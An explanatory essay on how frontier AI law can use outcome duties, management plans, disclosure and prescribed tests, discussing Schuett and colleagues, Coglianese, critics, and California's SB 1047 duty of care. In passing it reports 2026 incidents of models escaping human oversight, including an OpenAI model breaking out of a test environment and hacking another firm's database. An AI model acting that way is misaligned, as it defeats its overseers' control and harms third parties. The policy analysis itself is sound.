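# Outcome duties and prescribed practices in frontier AI legislation

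## What separates a duty about outcomes from a prescribed practice?

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models in existence. General-purpose models are hard to regulate because a single model can write software, explain a chemistry paper and draft a contract. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) takes the definition from the safety commitments that companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Which models meet it changes as the most capable models improve. Toner and Fist, drawing on a series of expert workshops in 2023, pointed out that people also use "frontier" for any model above a fixed level of risk. Over time, a model can stop being frontier in the first sense but remain so in the second, because it can fall far behind the leaders and still be just as dangerous. Statutes mostly define the models they cover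 by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under the law, and each statute sets its own.

Only a few companies train such models, because training them is so expensive. According to Toner and Fist, the largest models already cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train in 2023. The best-known of these companies in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and China has several of its own. These companies are the frontier developers, and the laws place their duties on them.

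The laws target catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass casualties or very large damage, and each statute sets its own figures for these. EU law uses a wider term, "systemic risk". The usual fears are that a model will help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, or that it will escape its operators' control. Toner and Fist reported in 2023 that prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had raised such concerns, and that experts disagreed about when or whether the dangers would arrive. Nobody has yet traced a disaster on that scale to an AI model, so lawmakers have no such accidents to learn from.

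An outcome duty requires a developer to reach or avoid a particular result and lets the developer choose the method. A prescribed practice is a specific act that the law requires, such as running a named test, adopting a safeguard or meeting a numerical limit. For example, a law could require a restaurant owner to avoid making customers ill, which is an outcome duty, or to keep the refrigerator below five degrees, which is a prescribed practice. Most frontier AI law falls somewhere between the two.

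### One danger as five obligations

Take a person with no laboratory training who wants to make a biological weapon. Scientific papers may describe the organism, but they rarely tell a beginner why an experiment failed or what to try next. The worry is that a capable model would. A legislature that wanted to deal with this one danger could write any of the following (the numbers in the last are invented):

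1. Strict liability: a developer shall pay for the harm whenever someone uses its model to make a biological weapon.
2. Duty of care: a developer shall take reasonable care to keep its model from helping anyone make a biological weapon.
3. Management-based duty: a developer shall write a plan for assessing and limiting this danger, and shall follow the plan.
4. Disclosure duty: a developer shall publish how it tested for this danger and what it found.
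5. Prescribed test with a pass mark: before release, a developer shall set 100 novices a fixed series of harmless laboratory tasks, half of the novices with the model's help and half without, and shall not release the model if the helped group completes over 10% more tasks.

| Obligation | Who decides what is safe enough | When | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The developer, at its own risk | Before release, though the bill comes after the harm | No misconduct needed: the developer owes payment once a victim proves harm and its cause |
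| Duty of care | A court, by comparison with a reasonable developer | After the conduct, and usually after harm | Precautions below the reasonable level |
| Management-based duty | The developer, in its plan | Before release, and at each revision of the plan | No plan, a plan without the required elements, or a departure from it |
| Disclosure duty | Nobody in law; readers judge for themselves | After publication | Silence, delay or a false statement |
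| Prescribed test | The legislature or an agency | Often before the model exists | Release without the test, or after a failed one |

A duty of care is an outcome duty only in the loose sense that it names the harm to prevent and leaves the precautions open. It judges the developer's conduct, and only strict liability attaches to the outcome itself. Suppose a developer hires biologists, tests its model for months and blocks every dangerous line of questioning anyone can think of, but a determined person still gets through by a route nobody foresaw and causes harm. The developer is liable under strict liability but probably not under a duty of care, because it did what a reasonable developer would have done. Now suppose a second developer tests nothing and no harm results. It owes nothing under strict liability, but it has still fallen short of reasonable care. A private plaintiff would have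 no injury to sue over, but a public authority could act if the statute gave it the power.

A developer can meet any of the other three kinds of duty without making its model safe. If it publishes an alarming test result and releases the model anyway, it has fully met its disclosure duty. If it writes a weak plan and follows it exactly, it has met a management-based duty, unless the statute sets some minimum for the plan. A developer whose model passes a prescribed test has also complied, even if all its own biologists think the model is dangerous.

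Disclosure is also hard to classify because, as Coglianese and Lazer (2003) argue in *Management-Based Regulation*, its category depends on the legislature's aim. If the legislature wants to inform the public, disclosure is the goal of the rule. But a disclosure duty meant to make managers notice a danger by forcing them to measure it is an elementary form of management-based regulation.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has studied this vocabulary for much of two decades. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a set of slides in which Coglianese (2019) presented a National Academies study, sorts rules by whether they command a means or an end, and by whether they target one link in the causal chain or the whole problem. In the novice test, "run the test" is a means and "stay under 10%" is an end, both aimed at a single link. A management-based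 duty is a means aimed at the whole problem, and a general duty or liability is an end aimed at the whole problem. Because general duties and liability share a category, the scheme cannot by itself show the difference between strict liability and a duty of care. The study committee also found that people used "prescriptive" and "performance-based" inconsistently, with "performance-based" sometimes covering measured results and sometimes management plans. Coglianese also warns that where only one method can reach a required end, a rule about ends leaves a firm no more freedom than a rule about means. For example, if a developer could get under 10% only by stripping certain biology papers from the training data, the 10% limit would in effect require it to strip them.

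### Paying for precision before or after

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the usual economic account, distinguishes rules from standards by when they are given their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A court gives a standard its content afterwards, when it decides whether a driver's speed was reasonable for the road and weather. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate matter, since a rule can be a single number or fill a hundred pages.

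Timing shifts the costs. A rule is expensive to write, because somebody has to find out in advance what the right conduct is. A standard is cheap to write and expensive to apply, because each person subject to it has to predict what a court will think, and then the court has to do the thinking. Frequency therefore matters. Let *W* be the cost of writing the law and *a* the cost of each application. Over *n* applications the total is *W* + *na*, and the rule comes out cheaper once

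*n* > (*W*<sub>rule</sub> − *W*<sub>standard</sub>) / (*a*<sub>standard</sub> − *a*<sub>rule</sub>).

In a made-up example, a rule costs $20 million to research and $0.1 million per application, while a standard costs $1 million to draft and $2 million per application. The rule costs $19 million more up front but saves $1.9 million per application, so the two break even at ten applications. Traffic law is applied more than ten times in a morning, so a rule would be cheaper there.

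If applying a law means a lawsuit, frontier AI might not produce enough applications in a decade to justify the cost of writing a detailed rule. There are few developers, and there will hopefully be very few disasters. On that count, a duty of care looks like better value, since it makes little sense to spend $20 million perfecting a rule that no court will ever apply.

But the same rarity deprives a standard of the precedent that normally makes it clearer. "Reasonable care" on the road is no longer vague because courts have decided an enormous number of collisions, and each judgment made the next one easier to predict. Precedent slowly turns a standard into something like a set of rules, but that can't happen with a handful of developers and almost no cases. A duty of care could be as unclear in its tenth year as in its first, and the first authoritative reading might come after mass casualties.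 Meanwhile, every developer has to guess how much care the duty requires, and the bold ones guess that it requires little. An agency can make the duty somewhat clearer by publishing guidance, or by bringing cases over careless conduct before anyone gets hurt, but it needs to be given the power and staff to do so.

Developers also apply the law outside lawsuits, because they have to work out what their duty means each time they release a model. If the industry makes thirty such decisions a year, then on the figures above the rule costs $23 million in the first year and the standard $61 million. The rule would be cheaper even if an agency had to rewrite it every year. The weak point in this calculation is the $20 million, which assumes that lawmakers can find the right answer if they spend enough. Where nobody yet knows which test separates a dangerous model from a safe one, spending more won't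 provide the answer, and an agency that writes a rule anyway will write one that is precise but inaccurate. How often the law is applied therefore doesn't settle the choice for frontier AI on its own, and some scholars, including Schuett and colleagues, would start with broad principles for reasons beyond cost.

### When neither the method nor the result will do

Under a management-based duty, the developer, which knows more about its models than any official, drafts its own rules in advance and at its own expense. Coglianese and Lazer divide a firm's work into planning, acting and output. Management-based rules govern planning, technology-based rules prescribe the action, and performance-based rules set a level for the output. In their account, performance-based rules are viable if government can measure the output cheaply. Technology-based rules are viable if the firms resemble one another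 and their technology is stable, because a method that works for one will work for all. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when neither condition holds.

Food safety is their clearest example. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require each plant to map its process, find the points where contamination could enter, set its own limit at each point, monitor the limits and correct any failure. The department does not approve the resulting plan beforehand, but it can inspect the plan and the records and find the plant in violation if the plan is inadequate.

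Frontier AI badly fails the condition that outcomes be measurable. The outcome that matters is the absence of an attack, and years without one carry little information. Ten years without a catastrophe would hardly help a regulator tell an annual risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 1,000, because such a decade would occur about 90% of the time under the first risk and about 99% of the time under the second.

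A regulator can measure a stand-in, such as the score on the novice test, but performance-based rules can work poorly when regulators cannot define, measure or monitor performance well, as Coglianese (2017) documents in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. In the notorious Volkswagen case, the company evaded American limits on nitrogen oxide emissions for seven years, as Coglianese recounts in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and Nash, describes an earlier case in which the makers of heavy-duty diesel engines agreed to pay $83 million after the Environmental Protection Agency sued them in 1998 for failing to cut emissions as the law required.

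Honest compliance can also defeat a rule's purpose. American regulators once required medicine bottles that children could not open. Manufacturers complied, but adults struggled to open the bottles too, and many left them open afterwards, which put children at greater risk of poisoning. A developer facing the novice test could likewise train its model to fail the tasks in the test but leave its ability at neighbouring tasks intact. The Regulatory Review essay concedes that gaming and tunnel vision can occur under any kind of regulation, but claims that performance standards make them more likely by fixing attention on a narrow target.

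Whether firms are alike enough for a fixed technology standard is less clear. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI is far too varied for fixed design standards or uniform performance tests. They recommend management-based regulation as a "leash" that gives firms flexibility under human oversight. But they are considering AI that ranges from self-driving cars to hiring software, whereas frontier developers are a few companies that train broadly similar models in broadly similar ways. Because those methods are not stable over time, they still fail Coglianese and Lazer's definition of a technology standard, which requires both likeness and stability. If frontier methods ever settled down, the argument against prescribing them would weaken sooner than it would for AI at large.

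### Making firms plan, and making them follow through

A duty to plan can achieve nothing if firms don't carry out their plans. Coglianese and Lazer model the problem in two steps. A firm first decides whether to plan, at a known cost *C*. Only after planning does it learn *M*, its net gain or loss from carrying out the plan. Without a mandate, it will plan if it expects *M* to exceed *C*, and it will follow through if *M* turns out to be positive. Where both conditions hold, no mandate is necessary. Where firms don't expect planning to be worth its cost but *M* usually turns out to be positive, the law need only require planning. Massachusetts tried this with toxic chemicals. Firms had to plan reductions but did not have to carry them out, and in one survey about 80% of facilities still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Where neither planning nor follow-through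 is in the firm's interest, which Coglianese and Lazer think is the most common case, the law has to require both and government has to be able to check both.

A law that requires firms to fix the problems they find, but not to look for them, can discourage firms from looking. In one example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million, so planning is worth $100,000 to it. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a problem the regulator then forces the firm to fix for $2 million, the expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the firm stops planning. Under such a law, an AI developer deciding how thoroughly to test whether its model can help with weapons would have a similar incentive to test less, since a thorough test may turn up a reason to delay a valuable release.

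Lawmakers must also decide how much to specify about the plan. The Massachusetts statute calls for an evaluation of "appropriate" technologies, a word that neither firms nor inspectors can apply with confidence. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents lists the phases of operation that written procedures must cover, from initial startup to emergency shutdown. Vague criteria are hard to enforce and easy for firms to interpret in their own favour, while tight criteria give up the flexibility that justified the approach. Inspectors also need expertise to check the plans. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 government audit which found that the meat inspectors, though present in every plant, typically lacked the technical knowledge to evaluate the new plans. Some regulators require a safety case before work begins, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system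 is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases developed from such requirements in hazardous industries. They became compulsory for British offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988.

Management-based regulation has a decent but not overwhelming record in other fields. Coglianese and Crum cite lower toxic air pollution in states with planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after the food safety rules. But Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judged the results unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make such strategies the mainstay of environmental protection. None of this evidence concerns disasters that have never happened, so it applies only partly to frontier AI.

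Few regulators rely on one type of rule. The agriculture department paired its planning duty with numerical limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. In the pipeline and offshore oil cases that Coglianese presented, every regulator used all the types, and the North Sea regimes had about as many rules as the American ones, despite their different emphasis. Coglianese and Crum leave room for the same mixture in AI. They would let the law prescribe a response where the danger is specific and the right response is clear. Their example is a rule requiring a chatbot to answer a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line.

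## Why do some scholars want the law to begin with broad duties, and who disagrees?

Even if a frontier AI law ends up mixing broad duties with prescribed practices, lawmakers have to decide which to write first. Schuett and colleagues would start with broad duties, which they call high-level principles, such as a requirement that developers reduce risks "to an acceptable level". They would make the law more rule-based as best practices emerge. They use "principle" for any requirement that leaves the developer to work out what to do, so the term covers outcome duties and many management-based duties. They first made the argument in 2024, when GPT-4 and Claude 3 were among the most capable models.

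Schuett and colleagues would pair broad principles with close oversight. Regulators would have powers to investigate, could demand a safety case before each new deployment, and might keep staff permanently in developers' offices. If a practice fell short, they could order the company to change it. Independent third parties would test models for dangerous capabilities and check that developers follow their own safety policies. This oversight requires officials who can tell a good safety case from a bad one. Without that expertise, the proposal would come close to self-regulation, so Schuett and colleagues also want governments to build it up urgently.

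### How much detail each practice can bear

The right level of detail differs from one requirement to the next. Schuett and colleagues first ask what the upper limit on a requirement's specificity should be, which depends mainly on how well people understand the risk and whether they know how to reduce it. They then ask whether the legislature, a regulator, or a body that writes voluntary standards should supply the detail. That depends on who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly, and whose interests match the public's. They apply these questions to nine practices that the British government listed before its AI Safety Summit in 2023.

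| Practice | How specific for now | Who could supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI frameworks | Abstract | Developers, under a regulator's eye |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming | Abstract, even in voluntary standards | Developers |
| Reporting to government and the public | Quite specific | Regulators |
| Security | In between | Regulators and standards bodies, with national security experts |
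| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Fairly specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for AI flaws | Regulators for software flaws; standards bodies and developers for AI flaws |
| Labels on AI-generated material | Rather specific, except for new problems such as AI agents | Standards bodies, drawing on developers' expertise |
| Research on AI risks | Mostly abstract | Government institutes for priorities; researchers for methods |
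| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | Standards bodies, for objectives but not techniques |
| Controls on training data | Abstract | Mostly developers; standards bodies could recommend practices |

Reporting rules can be specific because regulators routinely collect information and know roughly what to ask for. Evaluation methods are harder to prescribe. A model evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and red-teaming is an attempt to make it misbehave. The results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails a biology task when asked plainly might succeed with a search tool, a better prompt or further training. The best method can differ from model to model, and the developer's own staff usually know best which one to use. If a statute required one method for every model, a dangerous model could appear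 safe.

The law may also need to specify some parts of a practice in more detail than others. Established programmes for reporting software bugs protect the person who reports, state what they will pay, and allow publication after a set number of days, which pushes the company to fix the bug quickly. Lawmakers could copy most of these rules, but when somebody finds a new prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, the developer may not know how to fix the weakness, and a publication deadline might mostly help attackers.

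An abstract rule can still include numbers. Standards bodies could set a required level of resistance to prompts that attempt misuse and let developers choose the technique. This would be a performance standard for one link in the causal chain, and developers could game it, as with any performance standard.

The practices that are ready to be specified in detail mostly come from older fields such as cybersecurity. Those used to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release remain abstract, so for anyone worried about catastrophe, the scheme is specific mainly about the less important practices. Schuett and colleagues call their framework "a rather coarse tool" and say they are quite unsure where many of the practices belong.

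The approach has support in Britain. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an analysis of British AI policy, adopts it, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommends a principles-based bill that delegates technical details. That paper's contributors warned against writing companies' voluntary commitments into primary legislation, because some would be hard to turn into binding requirements. Schuett and colleagues think legislation could be at least as specific as the commitments companies made in Seoul.

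### Seven assumptions, and what happens without them

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions, A to G, and concede that heavier use of rules might be better if one or more of them is open to dispute. This concession is a little too simple, because some of these assumptions could fail without favouring rules.

Scholars who favor starting with broad duties assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that many safety practices are still at an early stage. If both assumptions were false, the case for starting with principles would largely collapse, since lawmakers could simply prescribe what works. If only one were false, much of the case would remain. Lawmakers could know exactly how a terrorist might use a model without knowing which safeguard would stop him, and a safeguard proven against last year's danger may do nothing about next year's.

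Assumption (C) is that developers are best placed to invent better safety practices, because they employ many of the leading researchers, pay well and can give them full access to models. A rule that prescribes today's method gives developers little reason to look for a better one. If universities or government institutes could invent better practices equally well, prescribing a method would do less harm, because they would continue to make progress and regulators could add the new practices to the next version of the rule.

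The argument also assumes that developers' incentives do not match the public interest (D). Schuett and colleagues admit that this could favour either principles or rules, since a company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also game a rule. They conclude that close oversight is needed. If the assumption were false, the law could drop much of that oversight and rely on the broad duty alone, which would move it further from rules. For reporting, though, they treat the same conflict of interest as a reason for specific requirements, presumably because regulators already know what information they want.

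Assumption (E) is that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. If they knew as much as developers, they could write the rules themselves. American nuclear regulators started with detailed rules written by in-house experts. They moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island and still seemed too burdensome. But unlike AI regulators, they started out with more relevant expertise than the industry, because the American military had developed nuclear technology first.

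The proposal depends most on (F), the assumption that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues consider judging much easier, and regulators can ask outside experts for help. The assumption seems plausible, just as a diner can recognize a bad meal without knowing how to cook. But the American meat inspectors' trouble with plants' safety plans is a discouraging precedent. If (F) is false because regulators can't judge a safety case, they can hardly enforce a broad duty, but they probably can't write good detailed rules either. They would be left with crude rules that anyone can check, such as a cap on the computation used in training.

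Finally, (G) frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty because they are a few companies with millions of customers and valuations in the billions. If the law came to cover smaller firms, rules would suit them better. Even a large company that can survive uncertainty won't necessarily respond to it with caution, because it can also afford lawyers to defend the most lenient reading of the law.

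### The case for rules set by government

In mid-September 2026, US senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). On 16 September, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate asking for firmer rules. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the advocacy group that posted the letter. They wanted Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies, to set mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards", require independent audits, and set a federal floor that states could exceed.

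Their reasons were mostly about trust. They pointed to incidents that summer in which models had escaped human oversight, and said companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They wrote that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies choose to disclose.

All this is about who sets the standards and has little to do with how detailed they should be. Schuett and colleagues could accept a binding government standard that consisted of one broad sentence.

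Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues more directly that "principles alone seldom make for useful legislative text". The group claims that over two years the three leading developers all retreated from their safety promises or found ways round them, with no outside standard to stop them. If that is right, broad duties have a serious problem, because a developer that interprets its own duty can reinterpret it when a deadline approaches. *Who Can Say No?*, a 2026 paper on control of frontier AI, likewise insists that "the laboratories being judged must not write the rules". Schuett and colleagues can answer that their regulator would overrule a self-serving interpretation, but that depends on how good the regulator is.

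Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants a "rules-based approach" to stopping deployment. By its account, the Trump administration created a de facto licensing scheme in June 2026, when it curbed the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. The group doesn't object to governments stopping a model, but it wants a clearly defined procedure for cases where a developer violates clear standards or a model poses substantial risks to public safety. Its full blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would let a senior federal official halt development or deployment immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These rules mostly bind the government, and "severe harm" is still a broad standard for the developer.

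The blueprint is closer to the principles-first view than one would expect from its slogans. Developers would still write their own frontier AI frameworks. A regulator would set minimum standards for those frameworks and periodically revise the standards based on what developers, government scientists and independent researchers had learned. Developers would have input on the standards, but "input is different from authorship". Government examiners would inspect safety practices from the start. Schuett and colleagues also want inspection inside the companies and more rules over time.

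They disagree about how soon detailed requirements should become binding and whether they can later be relaxed. Schuett and colleagues warn against excessive detail even in voluntary standards while the science is still immature. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a floor that never lowers the public's safety margin. It would allow technical requirements to be relaxed as safety research advances, but only if someone showed that the margin had not shrunk. That could be very hard to show, so a useless test might remain in force for years.

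In a press release by Rocco, Brad Carson, the group's president, compares AI companies with carmakers, banks and drug companies, which are already subject to clear federal rules. Banking is an awkward example for both camps. Schuett and colleagues cite British financial law, which requires firms to show that fair treatment of customers is central to their business, as an example of principles proving popular. But regulators retreated from principles-based financial regulation after the financial crisis, according to the legal scholar Julia Black, whose work is summarised in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026). The retreat shows that broad duties can lose political support after a disaster, but it doesn't show that detailed rules would have prevented the crisis.

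### The complaint that broad duties are too vague

Industry groups and free-market critics also oppose broad duties. In a statement carried by Kiowa County Press, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, called California's frontier AI bill both "untethered to measurable standards" and "overly prescriptive". Both criticisms can be true, because a law can require a great deal of paperwork without telling a company what would satisfy it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to a "vague" duty of care in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn and feared that it would slow AI development. That draft would require developers to prevent foreseeable harm, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains.

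The strongest form of the complaint is that enforcement is unpredictable. Developers already have to guess what a court will call reasonable, and a new administration may enforce the same words differently. The June restrictions make this a practical worry, since Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the administration's criteria as unspecified. Assumption (G) addresses only part of the complaint. A large company may be able to absorb the cost of a surprise, but that doesn't make the surprise fair, and a company that can't predict what officials will accept may spend its safety budget on the wrong precautions. Published guidance would help, but it would bring back some of the detail that the broad duty was meant to avoid.

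### What evidence could settle

Some of this disagreement is about values. Evidence can't determine how much legal certainty to give up for safety, or whether a company should write the rules that bind it, even if it knows the most.

Most of the assumptions are at least partly factual and can be checked. If independent teams keep reaching different answers when they evaluate the same model, the practices are still immature. Researchers could trace where useful safety techniques came from. Schuett and colleagues credit OpenAI with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, but one example proves little. Comparing successive versions of each developer's framework would test the charge of backsliding, although readers would have to judge whether a change weakened a promise or corrected a bad one. Records of delayed or cancelled releases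 would show whether legal uncertainty holds developers back.

Researchers could directly test the assumption about regulators' judgment. They could give government examiners a set of safety cases, some with serious flaws planted in them, and count how many flaws the examiners catch. They could then ask the same examiners to draft detailed rules for the same dangers, and have independent experts look for gaps in those rules.

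## What would a general duty of care ask of a frontier developer?

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have placed a broad duty of care on frontier developers, along with a long list of specific tasks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, so no court ever interpreted it. Its text still shows what a legislature might mean by reasonable care in this field, and how much it would have left to the courts.

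### What SB 1047 required

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), introduced by Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost above $100 million. It would also have covered versions of those models fine-tuned (trained further on new data) with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year.

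The bill called the outcome to avoid "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity counted too. The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, and harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

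Starting before training, developers had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and testing, they also had to take reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards. A separate clause banned release if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, without mentioning care. A developer that tested thoroughly but missed such a risk could have met its duty of care and still broken the ban, unless the court judged the risk only by what the developer could have known. New York later dropped a similar ban from its law.

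The bill also imposed specific duties alongside these broad ones. Before training, a developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. It had to write a safety and security protocol, put senior staff in charge of it and publish a redacted version. From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. The shutdown and the audit are prescribed practices, the protocol is a management-based duty, and publication is a disclosure duty. The bill therefore included most of the kinds of obligation that a legislature could apply to the bioweapon danger. It left out a prescribed test with a pass mark and strict liability, the latter of which Weil (2024) had urged in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*.

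The protocol connected the broad duty to the specific tasks. In it, a developer had to describe protections that would amount to reasonable care if they worked, and do so objectively enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. The developer then had to implement the protocol as written, so each developer would in effect have turned its own vague duty into a set of rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who supported the bill, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly consisted of having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

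But following the protocol would not have been a complete defence, because a court could have found the protocol itself too weak. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have had to consider the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risk. Under the bill, these considerations were "relevant but not conclusive".

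The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction before anyone got hurt, but could have sought fines for breaking the safety duties only if the violation had caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The fine for a first violation could not have exceeded 10% of the model's computing cost, which would be $10 million if that cost was $100 million.

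### What the governor objected to

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

Most of the reasons in Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) concern which models the bill covered. Newsom objected to a threshold based on cost and computation, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous, and the public could get a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. A legislature could meet both objections by changing what the bill covers while keeping the duty the same.

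The complaint about basic functions comes closest to an objection to the duty of care itself, but it is a stronger objection to the required protocol and annual audit. Reasonable care varies with the danger, so a developer would owe little extra care over a model's ability to summarise emails. The protocol and audit would have applied to every covered model, however small the danger.

Newsom's remaining reasons were about evidence. He wanted rules that followed from "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities and could keep pace with the technology. This is a fair criticism of fixed requirements but an odd one to make of a duty of care, since a court can apply the same words to each new generation of models. Newsom never mentioned reasonable care. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that safety protocols "must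 be adopted". The veto is therefore very weak evidence on whether a duty of care is workable. Senator Wiener's office replied that the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

### How a court decides what is reasonable

SB 1047 took its standard from negligence, the ordinary American law of carelessness. Bryan Choi explains in Lawfare that a person who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant, more likely than not, owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury.

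Courts generally don't hold people liable for harm they could not have foreseen. This matters most when a third party, such as a terrorist, does the damage. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, the modern trend is to excuse a defendant only if the third party's misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies have weakened that defence by publicly acknowledging that people might misuse their models. Still, foreseeability is a flexible concept, and some courts have shielded gunmakers from liability for foreseeable shootings because they thought such liability undesirable. SB 1047 would have removed much of this doubt from the attorney general's cases, because the legislature had named the harms and expressly included those that a model merely enabled.

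The duty also covers what happens inside the company. Van der Merwe et al. imagine researchers prompting a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escaping and damaging machines around the world. Something similar happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI model got out of a contained test environment and hacked another company's online database, as Ramakrishnan recounts in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a negligence case over such an escape, the court would have to decide whether the developer should have paid for better containment.

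The best-known test for such questions comes from a barge accident. In January 1944 a tug's crew was moving barges in New York Harbor when six of them broke loose. One, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker's propeller, sprang a leak and sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew about the leak, because the bargee who should have been aboard had left 21 hours before the barges broke away. Had the owner been careless in leaving the barge unattended? Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reduced the question to three quantities: the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the loss *L* if it did, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner was at fault if

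*B* < *PL*.

Hand put no figures into his formula. He held only that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away.

### Pricing a safeguard against a catastrophe

A safeguard rarely removes the whole danger, so the useful comparison is between its burden and the expected loss that it prevents. If *P*<sub>0</sub> is the probability of harm without the safeguard and *P*<sub>1</sub> the probability with it, the precaution is due when

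*B* < (*P*<sub>0</sub> − *P*<sub>1</sub>) × *L*.

Suppose a model could help someone start an epidemic that would do $100 billion of damage. (All the figures are invented.) Monitoring conversations for signs of weapons work would cost the developer $30 million a year and halve the probability of the attack. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 a year, monitoring lowers it by 1 in 2,000 and prevents an expected loss of $50 million a year. This is more than monitoring costs, so a developer that doesn't monitor is careless. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, monitoring prevents an expected loss of only $5 million, and the developer may reasonably skip it.

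The conclusion is reversed, although the model, the safeguard and the epidemic are the same. The table applies the calculation to three safeguards that each halve the probability but differ in cost.

| Yearly probability without the safeguard | Expected loss prevented per year | Safeguard costing $1 million | Safeguard costing $30 million | Safeguard costing $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $500 million | Due | Due | Not due |
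| 1 in 1,000 | $50 million | Due | Due | Not due |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 million | Due | Not due | Not due |

Nobody can measure the probability well enough to say which row is right, because years without an attack are such weak evidence about it. Experts can instead estimate the danger from several factors, such as how many people would try, how many of them would fail without a model's help, and how many would get past the existing safeguards. Each estimate is partly a guess, and the errors multiply. If there are four factors and each estimate is twice what it should be, the final figure is 16 times the correct one.

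This is a serious problem for a duty of care, but it doesn't affect every precaution equally. The $1 million safeguard is due in every row, and would be due unless the probability fell below 1 in 50,000. The $1 billion safeguard is due only if the probability is above 1 in 50. A court could be fairly confident about cheap precautions but less certain about the expensive ones in the middle, which may well include the most important.

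The size of the loss matters just as much. At SB 1047's minimum of $500 million in damage, halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 saves an expected $250,000 a year, too little to justify even the $1 million safeguard. Under the formula, a court would require costly precautions only if it took much larger disasters seriously.

The burden also includes losses to people other than the developer. If the monitoring system blocks legitimate questions from vaccine researchers, their lost work is part of the burden. Ramakrishnan gives this as one reason to prefer negligence to stricter forms of liability, which might discourage a developer from offering a capability whose benefits go mostly to other people.

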